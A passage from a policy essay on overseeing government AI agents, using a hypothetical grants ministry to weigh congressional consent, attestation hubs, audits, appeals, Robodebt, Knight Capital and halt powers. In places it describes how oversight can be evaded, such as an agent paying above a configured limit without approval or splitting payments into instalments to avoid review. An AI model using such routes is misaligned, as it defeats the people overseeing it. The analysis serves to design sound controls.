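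The closest match to O'Keefe's list is the 130 high-impact uses that AI Analytics places in law enforcement. The Federal Bureau of Investigation accounts for only nine of the high-impact uses, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. If the exception for narrow AI removed about two thirds of the 130, roughly 40 would remain, though that share is a guess. The number of votes a year would then depend on how long each approval lasted and how often a change to a system required a new one:

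| Uses that need consent | Votes a year if approvals last two years | Votes a year if approvals last four years | Votes a year if every system needs new consent annually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 445 (all high-impact uses) | 223 | 111 | 445 |
| 130 (law enforcement) | 65 | 33 | 130 |
| 40 (after the exception for narrow AI) | 20 | 10 | 40 |

Congress has passed at most 22 resolutions in a year under the Congressional Review Act, and those were short texts that members could not amend. A negotiated law about a complex system would take far more work. Ten such laws a year might be feasible, but 33 would be very ambitious and 223 would not be realistic.

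Congress could combine dozens of approvals in one bill, but members might then vote as the House did on Chadha, relying on a committee's word about files they had not read. In that case, the committee's staff would make most of the decisions. That may be acceptable for a routine renewal, but it gives up the public scrutiny that justifies asking Congress.

These numbers are a reason to have different reviewers for different systems. Congress could decide on a few dozen systems that might be used against the government's opponents. A central office could review the remaining few hundred high-impact uses, which include most of those affecting veterans' care and benefits. Agencies would have to review the rest themselves. FedScoop reports that the total rose by nearly 70% in a year, although some of the rise came from NASA listing research projects it had previously left out.

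### When an update needs new consent

Consent to one version of a system can quickly become outdated. Brookings warns that a trial launched today may be obsolete before it reaches full scale. O'Keefe proposes that each approval list the changes an agency may make without seeking new consent. Congress could allow maintenance, better interfaces and stronger security, but forbid the agency to adapt the software for riskier purposes.

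Replacing the underlying model is harder to classify, because the system might keep the same name and purpose but make different mistakes. Caputo proposes a "material-model-change trigger", under which an agency would ask whether the update changes how often the system approves or refuses people, which facts drive its decisions, how it treats particular groups, or its basic architecture. After a material change, the agency would have to update the dossier, give public notice and explain the expected effect. If the change effectively rewrote the rule that the system applies, the agency would have to follow the full procedure for amending a rule.

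The tests detect different problems. Suppose a new model at the ministry approves 60% of city applications and 40% of rural ones, where the old model approved 55% and 45%. If each group submits 5,000 applications a week, both models make 5,000 awards, so a test of the overall approval rate would miss the change, while a test of the effect on particular groups would show that the gap between city and rural approval rates had doubled.

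A strict trigger for new consent can also delay a correction. Correcting the definition of "current" could add up to 100 awards a week, or one percentage point. If any change above half a point needed new consent, the agent would keep refusing those people while the ministry waited for consent. The ministry should be able to correct a departure from the approved rule immediately and give notice afterwards. Somebody outside the digital unit would have to confirm that the change was a correction, since the unit could describe almost any change as one.

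M-25-21 already has a similar trigger. It calls for reassessment after a "significant modification", meaning a change that would make earlier evaluations misleading. But the agency that made the change also decides whether it was significant.

Congress could not vote on every material change, as the last column of the table suggests, and *Chadha* prevents it from leaving the decision to one of its committees. It could let an executive official approve moderate changes, but that official would probably depend on the President for her job. So the list of permitted changes may matter more than the original approval. If the list lets an agency replace the model freely, Congress will have consented to a system it has never examined.

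If the list is strict, an unrelated political decision could stop many systems at once. Government Executive found 25 mentions of Anthropic's Claude in the inventory, and reports that the Trump administration told agencies to stop using the company's software after its dispute with the Pentagon. If the approval for any of those systems had been tied to Claude, the agency would have had to suspend the system until Congress approved a replacement model. That would be disruptive, but it would also keep a president from quickly replacing a model that refuses certain orders with a more obedient one.

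### Gridlock and lack of expertise

O'Keefe accepts that a polarised Congress might block useful systems, but he replies that automating the executive without stronger congressional oversight would be disastrous, and that Congress already involves itself closely in major defence purchases. His argument is persuasive for a system that could direct investigations at political opponents, because the government can carry on with human investigators while Congress argues. It is much less persuasive for a system that administers benefits, where a delay might leave people with a slower, less accurate service.

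Because of the filibuster, a bill approving an AI system's deployment would usually need 60 votes in the Senate, and so some support from the opposition. Requiring only a simple majority, as the Congressional Review Act does, would make approval easier, but a president whose party controlled both houses could then get consent from his allies alone. Congress could instead keep the 60-vote threshold and guarantee every proposal a vote within a fixed time. Leaders could then not block a proposal by ignoring it, and one party usually could not approve it alone.

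Expiry dates would force a sound system to stop if Congress missed the date for reasons unrelated to AI. A 43-day government shutdown in 2025 delayed even the publication of the inventory. Staggering the dates would reduce the damage, as would allowing one short extension while a renewal was pending. If the extension renewed automatically, Congress's inaction would again count as consent.

O'Keefe relies mainly on the Congressional AI Research Office for expertise. He would give it secure computers and staff with security clearance to assess classified systems, and a place where members could try out prototypes. The majority party would get more of the funding, with protections for the minority. Caputo adds that AI tools could help congressional staff search long records and see which assumptions a conclusion depends on, though he warns that no tool will make legislators want to oversee an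 agency. Some of the most useful questions need little technical knowledge. For example, a member could ask who marked the ministry's test cases, and would learn that the digital unit marked them using its own definition of "current".

### Approving a use and approving a model

Approval under O'Keefe's scheme would cover a particular use by a particular part of government. In May 2026, by contrast, the White House was considering a federal review of new AI models before companies released them. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, points out that the review would not necessarily have blocked a release. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tested models under voluntary agreements with several companies. Hatheway thought neither arrangement was independent enough, partly because the companies would help design the review.

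In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) opposes compulsory approval of models. He rejects the comparison with drug licensing because a drug has fixed properties and measurable risks, whereas people can use a language model in almost unlimited ways. He argues that a certificate would therefore give false assurance, and that the cost of obtaining one would favour large companies over new ones. He would rather rely on companies' reputations and on lawsuits, and cites Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model from the public because of its hacking abilities. But Hatheway concludes from the same decision that the public was relying on the discretion of a few executives.

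Lyons's point about unlimited uses is much weaker against approving a single use. A reviewer of the ministry's agent knows what kind of applications it will receive, what it may pay and which rules it should apply, so she can test it on realistic cases. Approving uses would also burden new companies less, because only those selling to the government for protected purposes would need approval, and Congress would help pay for their prototypes.

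But controls on government uses cannot stop a criminal from using a publicly available model to break into a hospital's computers. If a model is dangerous in almost anyone's hands, somebody has to be able to stop its release. A release review would come too early to catch the ministry's mistake, because the digital unit chose its definition of "current" after the developer released the model.

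## Approval at the moment of action

People who approve a system before it starts work can judge it only by tests and descriptions. A check at the moment of action can also use the facts of the case, such as whether a theatre about to receive 40,000 euros still exists. In these designs, the agent may read, plan and draft freely, but it cannot carry out certain acts alone. Another person or program controls the means to carry out those acts, and releases them only if the act meets stated conditions.

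Bucci and Lu recommend separating execution from analysis and recommendation. They also warn against assuming that a system will enforce a rule merely because someone has configured it. If the digital unit tells the ministry's agent to seek approval for awards above 10,000 euros, the agent can still pay them without asking. The bank can prevent this by rejecting every payment order above that amount that arrives without approval.

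### Choosing which acts to hold

The ministry's agent makes about one decision a minute, so people can approve only a small share of them. The usual candidates for approval are acts that are large, hard to reverse or new to the agent, and acts that affect somebody's rights.

A rough calculation shows how the first three of these interact. Suppose a check costs 50 euros in staff time and delay, and catches 80% of mistaken awards. At the agent's 2% error rate, the check is worth its cost if a mistaken award would lose the ministry more than 3,125 euros (50 ÷ (0.02 × 0.8)). If the ministry could recover nine tenths of the money, only awards above 31,250 euros would justify a check. If the agent got 10% of an unfamiliar type of application wrong and the money was unrecoverable, the threshold would fall to 625 euros. All three figures are somewhat too low, because the calculation leaves out the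 sound awards that a checker would block by mistake.

Novelty is the hardest of these to use because nobody knows the agent's error rate on applications it has never seen. The ministry would have to rely on signs of novelty, such as a recipient's first award, a bank account that changed last month, or a category with few past decisions.

Money is a poor measure of harm to rights. An 800-euro grant for hearing equipment may matter more to the applicant than 40,000 euros to a theatre, and the law may entitle her to a hearing whatever the cost. Protecting rights is also a reason to hold some refusals for approval. Most designs concentrate on payments because they are visible and hard to undo, but a refusal involves no payment, so a check on payments would help none of the 100 people the agent wrongly refuses each week.

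An automated gatekeeper could decide which acts to stop, in place of a fixed list. The ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, describes a proposed "Scientist AI", a system with no goals of its own that would halt another system's action if the estimated probability of a dangerous outcome passed a set threshold. It could catch acts that nobody had thought to list. But its decisions would depend on the estimate, and a gatekeeper that used the digital unit's definition of "current" would not rate the 100 refusals as dangerous. A fixed list is cruder, but an outsider can easily check whether the operator followed it.

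Whoever writes the list of actions that need approval has a good deal of power. A digital unit under pressure to work quickly would prefer a short list, so somebody outside the unit should approve it and any change to it. The list should include any widening of the agent's own permissions, which Bucci and Lu think should always get an explicit review. It should also count payments by each recipient's total for the year, or the agent could avoid approval by paying in instalments.

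### How the attestation model works

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) sets out a detailed design for the acts on such a list, starting from how institutions treat doctors. An American doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a verified patient record, a check for dangerous interactions and a valid registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration, each from a different source, but nobody monitors how she thinks. The comparison oversimplifies a little, because medical boards do examine a doctor's judgement after a complaint, and judges have to publish their reasons. Still, requiring evidence at the point of action is probably the part of institutional practice that software can copy most easily.

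The design relies on *attestations*, which are signed statements by an authority that a particular fact is true. Suppose a rural theatre company applies for 40,000 euros to repair its roof. The agent decides to award the money, and the ministry holds every award above 10,000 euros.

The agent first declares its intent to pay the theatre. A separate program, the *governance hub*, replies with a random identifier for this payment alone and a list of the required evidence. The ministry should have the hub record the amount and the bank account at this point, so that the agent cannot collect evidence for one payment and then make a different one.

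The agent then asks each authority for its attestation. For this grant, the ministry might require four:

| Authority | What it attests | Evidence expires after |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor outside the digital unit | The project meets the published standard of merit | 30 days |
| Company register | The theatre is not in liquidation | 1 day |
| Grants register | The dates of the theatre's last grant | 1 day |
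| The theatre's bank | The account belongs to the theatre | 1 hour |

Each authority signs its evidence with its own cryptographic key. The agent does not hold these keys, so it can carry the evidence to the hub but cannot forge or alter it. The signature also covers the identifier and the expiry time, which stops the agent from reusing last year's clearance or another theatre's. Since the pieces of evidence expire at different times, the agent should approach the assessor first and the bank last.

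The hub first checks that every signature matches a key registered in advance, that every attestation carries the right identifier, and that no attestation is expired or missing. It then applies a fixed rule to the grant itself, which here would allow the payment if the assessor approved the project, the theatre is solvent and has no grant still running, and the account belongs to the theatre. The rule always gives the same result for the same facts, whereas a language model may answer the same question differently each time.

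The hub blocks the payment unless all requirements are met. If it allows the payment, it either orders the payment itself or gives the agent a permission that works only for that payment. It also records the decision in a permanent log. Each entry contains a code computed from earlier entries, so altering an old entry would invalidate the later ones. An auditor could then repeat the hub's decision years later without having to trust the digital unit. The ministry should regularly deposit copies of the latest code with an outsider, because an operator with the only copy of the log could rewrite all of it.

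A completed act produces a signed receipt, which can serve as evidence for a later act. For example, the ministry could split the theatre's grant in two and release the second half only once it had the receipt for the first and a surveyor's attestation that work had begun.

Refusal by default gives every authority on the list a veto. If the grants register is offline, the theatre waits. Bucci and Lu want systems to refuse even during an outage, since otherwise anyone who could break a check could get round it. But an official at the register who disliked the theatre could also block the grant without giving a reason, by never answering. The ministry would need a deadline for answers and someone the theatre could complain to when an authority missed it.

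The fixed rule also does less than it appears to when a decision calls for judgement. A register cannot show whether a roof repair is among the projects that will do most for the region. The assessor has to decide that, and the hub only checks that she approved it. Similarly, in Salfeld-Nebgen's own example of a software release, the rule requires passing tests and no serious security flaws, which a computer can check, but also at least two approvals, which presumably come from people who have read the code.

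The model suits a small number of important acts. If 100 of the 10,000 weekly decisions were awards above 10,000 euros, the assessor would have about 20 files to read each working day. Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that collecting several attestations may be disproportionate for routine work. He has built a prototype and worked through two examples, the software release and a medical prescription, so the case for the model rests on its logic and on long experience with similar human arrangements, not yet on a measured reduction in errors.

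### What the model cannot catch

The hub can confirm that the company register signed a statement, but not that the statement is true. It will pay if somebody has filed forged papers with the register or stolen an authority's key. Several signatures protect less than they seem to if the authorities copy from one another, because one false entry in the company register could then produce two valid attestations. And if the digital unit controlled the list of registered keys, it could enter its own keys under the authorities' names. Salfeld-Nebgen treats the authorities' honesty and independence as assumptions on which the whole design depends.

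Facts can also change after an authority has checked them. Suppose the company register confirms at nine in the morning that the theatre is solvent, a court puts it into liquidation at noon, and the hub pays at two. The evidence was valid for a day, so the hub made no error. A shorter expiry time would narrow the gap between check and payment, and a fresh query just before payment would narrow it further, but neither can close it. The ministry can let the assessor's judgement stand for a month because a project's merit rarely changes quickly.

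A wrong rule is more serious, because the model applies it exactly as written. Suppose a second theatre's grant began in January and ended in March, but the agent misreads "current" and refuses the theatre. If the hub checks only payments, the refusal never reaches it. If the ministry also held refusals for approval, the grants register would correctly confirm both dates, but a rule written by the digital unit would still count the grant as current and let the refusal through. A rule written by somebody who had read the ministry's policy independently would block it. This check needs only one automated query, so the ministry could run it on every refusal of this type. An auditor could also search the log for refused applicants whose grants had already ended.

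Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that controls written by the deploying organisation alone may settle what an agent can reach, but not under whose authority it acts. They propose registering each agent as a legal object tied to an identified person or organisation, and attaching machine-readable legal terms that a program evaluates under current law each time the agent acts. This would help if parliament changed the grant rules and the digital unit was slow to notice. It would still require interpretation because, as Bucci and Lu note, organisations usually state their policies in ordinary language, and somebody has to translate them into rules that a computer can apply. The digital unit made its mistake in that translation, so having someone else do or check it matters more than giving the result legal form.

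Finally, someone can pursue a harmful aim entirely through proper steps. Salfeld-Nebgen compares this to a doctor who writes a formally valid prescription for an illegitimate purpose. A businessman might set up five cultural associations and have each apply to the ministry for 40,000 euros. Each association exists, owns its account, has no other grant and proposes a decent project, so the hub approves all five payments and he controls 200,000 euros. The minister could also have the agent invite applications only from districts that vote for her party. Every grant would then meet the conditions, and the hub would never see the invitations.

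The ministry could add a condition on common ownership, and the log would make the totals easy to compute. That would stop the businessman, but only if somebody had thought of his method beforehand. Salfeld-Nebgen recommends human review of new or unusual patterns alongside the hub, so somebody still has to look at many acts together.

### One approver, two approvers or a waiting period

When an act needs human judgement, the simplest arrangement is to have one person approve it. This is cheap and makes responsibility easy to trace, but it also lets a single careless, frightened or bribed official release a payment. The value of the approval depends on what the official sees and how long she has. *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (DG Humana, 2026) describes a hypothetical housing clerk who has 40 minutes to check a ranked list of 200 applicants, or 12 seconds for each name,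 even before fatigue sets in. She may move any name, but the list gives only a one-line reason for each placement and doesn't show what the ranking left out, so she has almost no basis for deciding which ones to move.

If two people must both approve a payment, one corrupt official cannot release it alone, but either of them can block it. Requiring both therefore reduces wrongful approvals and increases wrongful blocks, by amounts that depend on how often the two make the same mistakes. Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, for example, requires two people to confirm a remote biometric identification.

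The two people the act requires need not be fully independent of each other. According to recital 73, part of the explanatory text before the articles, both may work for the same organisation, one of them may be the person using the system, and an automatic record of each confirmation could be sufficient. Two members of the digital unit could satisfy a rule like that and still confirm all 100 wrongful refusals, because both would apply the unit's definition. The ministry would do better to take one approver from outside the unit and hide each approver's answer from the other until both had decided. This is slow, so it suits rare actions that weaken later checks, such as raising the agent's payment limit or registering a new authority's key with the hub.

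A waiting period reverses the default, so that an act proceeds unless somebody objects in time. Some blockchain protocols, called *optimistic rollups*, work this way. They process transactions away from the main Ethereum network and post the results there. Withdrawals from the larger rollups typically wait about a week, so that a watcher who finds a false result can prove it wrong before the money leaves. One honest and competent watcher is enough to stop a false result. This works because the data are public, a computer can recompute the correct result, and whoever posts a false one stands to lose a deposit.

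Grant decisions have none of these features. Most of the files are private, no computer can settle whether a project has merit, and the agent has no deposit to lose. A waiting period at the ministry would therefore need people with both a reason to object and useful information. For large awards, the ministry could publish the recipient, amount and purpose for ten days. Neighbours and rival companies may well know that the theatre closed in the spring, even if no register has recorded it yet. Rivals would also have a reason to object to sound awards, so the ministry should consider only objections that give a specific ground.

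A waiting period is more valuable for refusals than for approvals. The ministry could send each applicant the proposed refusal with its reason and allow ten days for a reply. Many of the 100 people would know that their grants had ended and could prove it with a single letter, which nobody inside the ministry had thought to look for. If only 30 replied, a reviewer who received 30 almost identical objections in a week would have good reason to suspect the rule itself, and could then help the 70 who had not replied. A ten-day delay also does less harm to someone about to be refused than to someone waiting for money.

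The replies would have to go to a person outside the digital unit. If the agent refused 5,000 applicants a week and one in ten objected, that person would have 500 objections to read each week. Many would concern the merit of a project and would take time to answer. She could sort them by the rule the agent had cited and start with those that depended on a fact she could check.

### What Article 14, Singapore and the EU's advisers ask for

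Article 14 also requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine. These requirements make the powers to override and halt more useful, since a person who does not understand a system will seldom know when to stop it. But an operator could meet all the requirements and still let the agent make a payment before anyone approves it.

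The article has not yet taken effect. Its duties would have applied from August 2026, but an amending law in force since July postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, including biometric identification and many systems in policing and welfare, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, the act might not cover the ministry's agent, because its category for public benefits concerns essential assistance to individuals, and a grant for a theatre roof is unlikely to count as that.

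Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, comes closer to approval at the moment of action. It advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can access, and to define checkpoints at which a person must approve what the agent is about to do. It suggests checkpoints for cases such as high-stakes acts, irreversible acts and unusual behaviour by the agent, which is close to the list above. It also advises organisations to check that human oversight remains effective over time. The framework is voluntary and lets the deploying organisation choose both the checkpoints and the approvers, so a digital unit could follow it conscientiously and still appoint its own staff as approvers.

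The European Commission's chief scientific advisers and its advisory group on ethics have since drawn a similar distinction. Their joint statement of 16 November 2026, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, argues that lower-risk applications may move faster, while deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse need stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards. These criteria apply to whole deployments, so a grants agent might pass as fairly low-risk even if a few of its payments were large and irrecoverable. If the ministry also applied them to single acts, it could run most of the agent's work quickly and hold the rest.

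The advisers also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that develop them. They warned against compromising existing legislation less than four months after the law that postponed Article 14. The seven scientific advisers serve in a personal capacity and act independently, according to the European Commission's *About the advisors*, but the Commission may ignore their advice.

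The statement's abstract calls for safeguarding "human agency", and DG Humana asks whose, since the operator, the overseer and the person affected by a decision may each need something different. An assessor's signature on the theatre's grant gives an overseer a say, but the applicant has a say only if the ministry shows her the proposed refusal while she can still respond.

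## Review after the act and the power to suspend

The ministry can hold only a small share of the agent's 10,000 weekly decisions for approval, so most take effect before any person has seen them. Later review can correct a refused applicant's case, although she will already have waited for weeks. If it reveals the agent's misreading of "current", it can also prevent the 100 refusals that would otherwise follow next week.

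### Fire alarms and police patrols

An overseer can wait for complaints or go looking for problems. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, called these approaches "fire alarms" and "police patrols" when describing how the US Congress watches federal agencies. With fire alarms, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to find out what an agency has done and to object, and acts when they do. With police patrols, Congress examines a selection of the agency's work on its own initiative. McCubbins and Schwartz thought fire alarms were usually more efficient, and that legislators who relied on them had not abandoned their duty.

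Legislators also have self-interested reasons to prefer alarms. Patrols are routine work that wins few votes, while a scandal attracts headlines, according to Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016). This preference is only a tendency, since Congress also does a good deal of oversight that no complaint has prompted.

An alarm works only if the person harmed knows about the harm, suspects a mistake, and has the time and confidence to object. The 100 applicants know the agent refused them, but many will assume it applied the rule correctly. People who received awards by mistake have no reason to report them. A rural applicant cannot see from her letter that the agent approves fewer rural applications than urban ones. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh add that automated decisions often leave citizens to prove their innocence, which is hardest for people who lack money, legal help or fluency in the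 language. The number of complaints is therefore a poor measure of errors.

Patrols miss other problems. An inspector reads only some of the files, so her sample may not include a rare fault, however serious. She may also read a faulty file without noticing the fault.

### What a random sample can find

The misreading of "current" affects 100 decisions in 10,000, or 1%. If an auditor draws 300 decisions at random, the chance that she misses all the affected ones is about 5% (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049), so the chance that she draws at least one is about 95%. The total number of decisions hardly matters. A sample of 300 would do almost exactly as well if the ministry made a million decisions a week. The share affected matters a great deal:

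| Share of decisions affected | Chance that 300 files include at least one | Files needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

A fault of the kind in the last row harms one applicant a week, so an auditor would have to read every file for three weeks to be fairly sure of finding it. A complaint from that applicant would reveal it with much less work.

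The auditor must also recognise the fault. Suppose there is a 50% chance that she knows the ministry's rule well enough to see that a grant that ended in March is not current. Her chance of finding the fault then falls to about 48%, and reading 3,000 files would raise it only to 50%, because an auditor who misunderstands the rule will misjudge every file the same way. A second auditor with separate training would help more than a larger sample.

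If she finds no errors of this kind, she can be about 95% confident that they affect fewer than 1% of decisions. That still allows for nearly 100 wrongful refusals a week, even though a press officer might well call the result a clean audit.

Complaints can greatly reduce the work of an audit by showing where to look. If 400 refusals a week cite a current grant and 100 of them are wrong, a random sample of 11 has a 96% chance of including at least one wrong refusal. Three similar complaints would be enough reason to pull those 11 files.

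### Appeals to a person

The most familiar way to trigger review after the act is an appeal. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, that have the person's explicit consent, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A ministry would normally rely on the third, which leaves the safeguards to whoever drafts the authorising law. The regulation protects only individuals, so a theatre company could not invoke this right against the agent as a sculptor could.

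Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an operator could add a nominal human reviewer and claim that the article no longer applies. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this loophole in 2023, when it held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen Article 22. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), objects in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that a company could then justify automated decisions by designing its service to depend on them. The member states appeared to drop the change from their first draft in February, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The German news report *Datenschutz-Reform* also describes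 the draft as keeping the ban on fully automated decisions, but calls it only a first signal. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament will start once Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Article 22 remains unchanged until the two sides agree on a new text.

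An appeal can help only an applicant who has some idea of what went wrong. Caputo suggests that AI tools could explain each refusal from the case file and tell the applicant which evidence would help and when it is due. An explanation that named the old grant and its dates would let many of the 100 people spot the mistake themselves. Caputo also warns that an agency might word its explanations to discourage appeals. Since a model's stated reason may not be its real one, he would check each citation against the file and test the reason on similar cases.

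Who hears an appeal matters as much as the right to appeal. Article 22 does not require the reviewer to be independent of the operator, and an official from the digital unit would uphold all 100 refusals. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) makes the same point about scientific journals run by AI agents, where appeals may repeat the original bias unless they are "genuinely independent".

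Even good appeals correct one case at a time. If five of the 100 people appealed each week and all five won, the ministry would reverse 260 refusals in a year and leave 4,940 in place. It could avoid this by reopening every refusal that cites a rule whenever an appeal over that rule's meaning succeeds.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Australia had no such safeguard. Its Robodebt scheme divided a welfare recipient's yearly income, taken from tax records, evenly across the year's fortnights. Somebody who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, then lost her job and claimed benefits, appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, and so to owe money. In 2023, a Royal Commission into the scheme found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that this method was inconsistent with the law.

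In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt, and he ruled the same way in several later cases. The department neither appealed nor changed its method, and because the tribunal did not publish such rulings, few other recipients could learn of them. The national ombudsman also investigated that year. An *ombudsman* examines complaints against public bodies and can usually recommend a remedy but not order one. The ombudsman's office did not decide whether the debts were lawful, and the Royal Commission concluded that officials had misled the office.

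The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, two years and eight months after Carney's first ruling and shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. By then it had demanded about A$1.7 billion from the 433,000 people in the scheme and collected roughly A$750 million of it, according to the Federal Court's judgment on a later settlement. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh recount testimony from mothers that their sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

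Dutch courts prolonged the harm done by the tax office, which made parents repay a whole year's childcare benefit if they could not prove they had paid a small part of the costs. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this reading of the law until October 2019. The national ombudsman had reported in August 2017 that the office had treated more than 200 families unfairly, and recommended compensation, but the office was free to ignore his recommendation.

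In December 2020, a parliamentary committee reported in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed legislators and judges as well as the tax office. The government resigned the following month. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh put the number of families wrongly accused of fraud at about 35,000. They date the accusations to 2021, although most of the harm had occurred years earlier, and they overstate the software's role. A risk model that used nationality helped choose which parents officials would investigate, and people then applied the repayment rule.

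In both countries an outsider identified the problem in 2017, but the government changed course only in late 2019. Carney could set aside the debt in front of him but not the method that produced it, and the Dutch ombudsman could not order anything. Neither country had a reviewer who could both identify the fault and halt the whole class of decisions. Both cases are famous because review came so late, so we cannot infer from them how often it comes in time.

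### Courts that defer to an audit

Caputo proposes that courts ask whether an agency has had its AI system properly audited. A judge cannot easily tell whether a model weighs evidence sensibly, and an agency asked for its reasons may give a plausible explanation composed afterwards. If the agency has kept the dossier he proposes, tested and monitored the system, and obtained independent confirmation that all this met set standards, the court would presume that the technical parts of the agency's decisions were reasonable. He calls this *deference to audit*.

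The proposal rewards agencies for looking for faults, whereas present law mostly rewards them for writing defensive paperwork. One evaluation can support thousands of decisions, so the work of review need not grow as fast as the number of cases. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the auditors had missed, but not by arguing that AI systems are untrustworthy in general. The dossier would give her evidence to work with.

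This is hard for an individual applicant, who sees one refusal and has perhaps 800 euros at stake. An advice charity or a trade union could search the dossier for a pattern, but somebody would have to pay for the experts. The presumption is also only as reliable as the audit. If the ministry's auditors accepted test cases that the digital unit had marked, the agent would pass, and the 100 applicants would be worse off in court than if nobody had audited it.

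The distinction between technical and legal questions offers some protection. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. If the bar on current grants were in an American statute, a judge would decide what "current" means, and an audit would not entitle the agency to any deference on that question. Agencies would therefore have an incentive to present legal interpretations as technical settings, and courts would need to watch for that.

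Caputo accepts that an agency's own auditors may share the blind spots of the teams they examine. His outside auditors would include the Government Accountability Office and the agencies' inspectors general, whom the President can dismiss.

A court that finds a fault must still decide how much to undo. Cancelling a year of the ministry agent's decisions would reopen 520,000 cases, of which about 509,600 were sound. Caputo thinks returning the matter to the agency without cancelling anything will often be better, although cancellation may be necessary if a system has systematically denied people what they were due. A court can also issue a narrow order. It could require the ministry to make a new decision on every refusal that cites a current grant, which would cover all 5,200 people wronged in a year without reopening any awards. If the software's vendor claims its design is a trade secret,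 the judge can let the challenger's experts examine it in confidence.

### What should trigger a halt

Courts took years to stop Robodebt, whereas Knight Capital, an American share-trading firm, lost about 460 million dollars in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, set out the causes in an order of October 2013. Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, an old program kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received, turning 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

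Knight had the warnings and limits it needed, but had not set them up to trigger any action. Its systems sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them because the firm did not treat such messages as alerts. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no control blocked orders once the account passed it. Engineers trying to fix the problem removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which increased the losses.

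An SEC rule already required brokers to have automatic controls that reject orders above preset financial limits. Knight paid 12 million dollars to settle charges that it had broken this rule. The episode is good evidence for automatic limits, but it also shows that when a rule lets firms build their own limits, somebody must test whether they work. EU rules also require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

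Stock exchanges themselves also halt trading. Under current American rules, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 share index halts the whole market for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. (The 15-minute halts do not apply near the close.) Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, value these *circuit breakers* because somebody chose the threshold "when everyone was calm". An official who must decide on the spot whether to halt a minister's favourite programme has many reasons to delay, but with a threshold fixed in advance she does not have to make that decision.

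Choosing how many errors should trigger a halt involves the same trade-off as any veto. Suppose the ministry's auditor reads 300 random files a week and recognises every error. At the agent's usual error rate of 2%, she will find six on average. With a threshold of 13 errors, chance alone would cause a halt roughly once every two and a half years, but if the agent's error rate doubled, the threshold would be reached in only about four weeks out of ten. A threshold of ten would catch the doubled rate in about three weeks out of four, but would also cause some four needless halts a year. The lower threshold makes sense if a halt affects only refusals and staff can take them over, and the higher one if a halt would stop everyone's payments.

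Neither threshold would catch the misreading of "current", because both respond to change and those 100 refusals have been part of the usual 2% since the agent's first day. Limits on volume can help with some faults that are present from the start. Robodebt reportedly sent about as many letters in a week as the department had previously sent in a year, so a cap on new cases would have stopped it almost immediately. For the other faults, a person has to be able to order a halt based on a few revealing files.

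### An outside supervisor with a tested stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the AI industry lacks an outsider with the power to stop anything. Anthropic has promised to put independent evaluators inside the company, but Rosenbacke and colleagues know of no leading AI company that has described an outsider with this power. They contrast this with bank supervision, which they think works because the bank does not choose whether to pay its supervisor, everyone knows the steps from a question to a warning to an order, and the last step is an action such as freezing a product.

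One proposal would use contracts to turn evaluators into supervisors. A common fund would pay them, so that no company paid its own supervisor. A concern would go to a named senior person, then to the company's board, and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. The supervisor could halt only the acts on a short published list: starting a very large training run, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. The person who held this power would not report to the chief executive.

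Their most useful argument is that a power to stop should not count as real until somebody has used it or tested it in front of an independent observer. At the ministry, the overseer could order an unannounced halt to one class of decisions every three months and count how many still got through. At one decision a minute, a halt that took two hours to take effect across the digital unit would let about 120 through. Such a drill would have exposed Knight's unconnected limit before an emergency.

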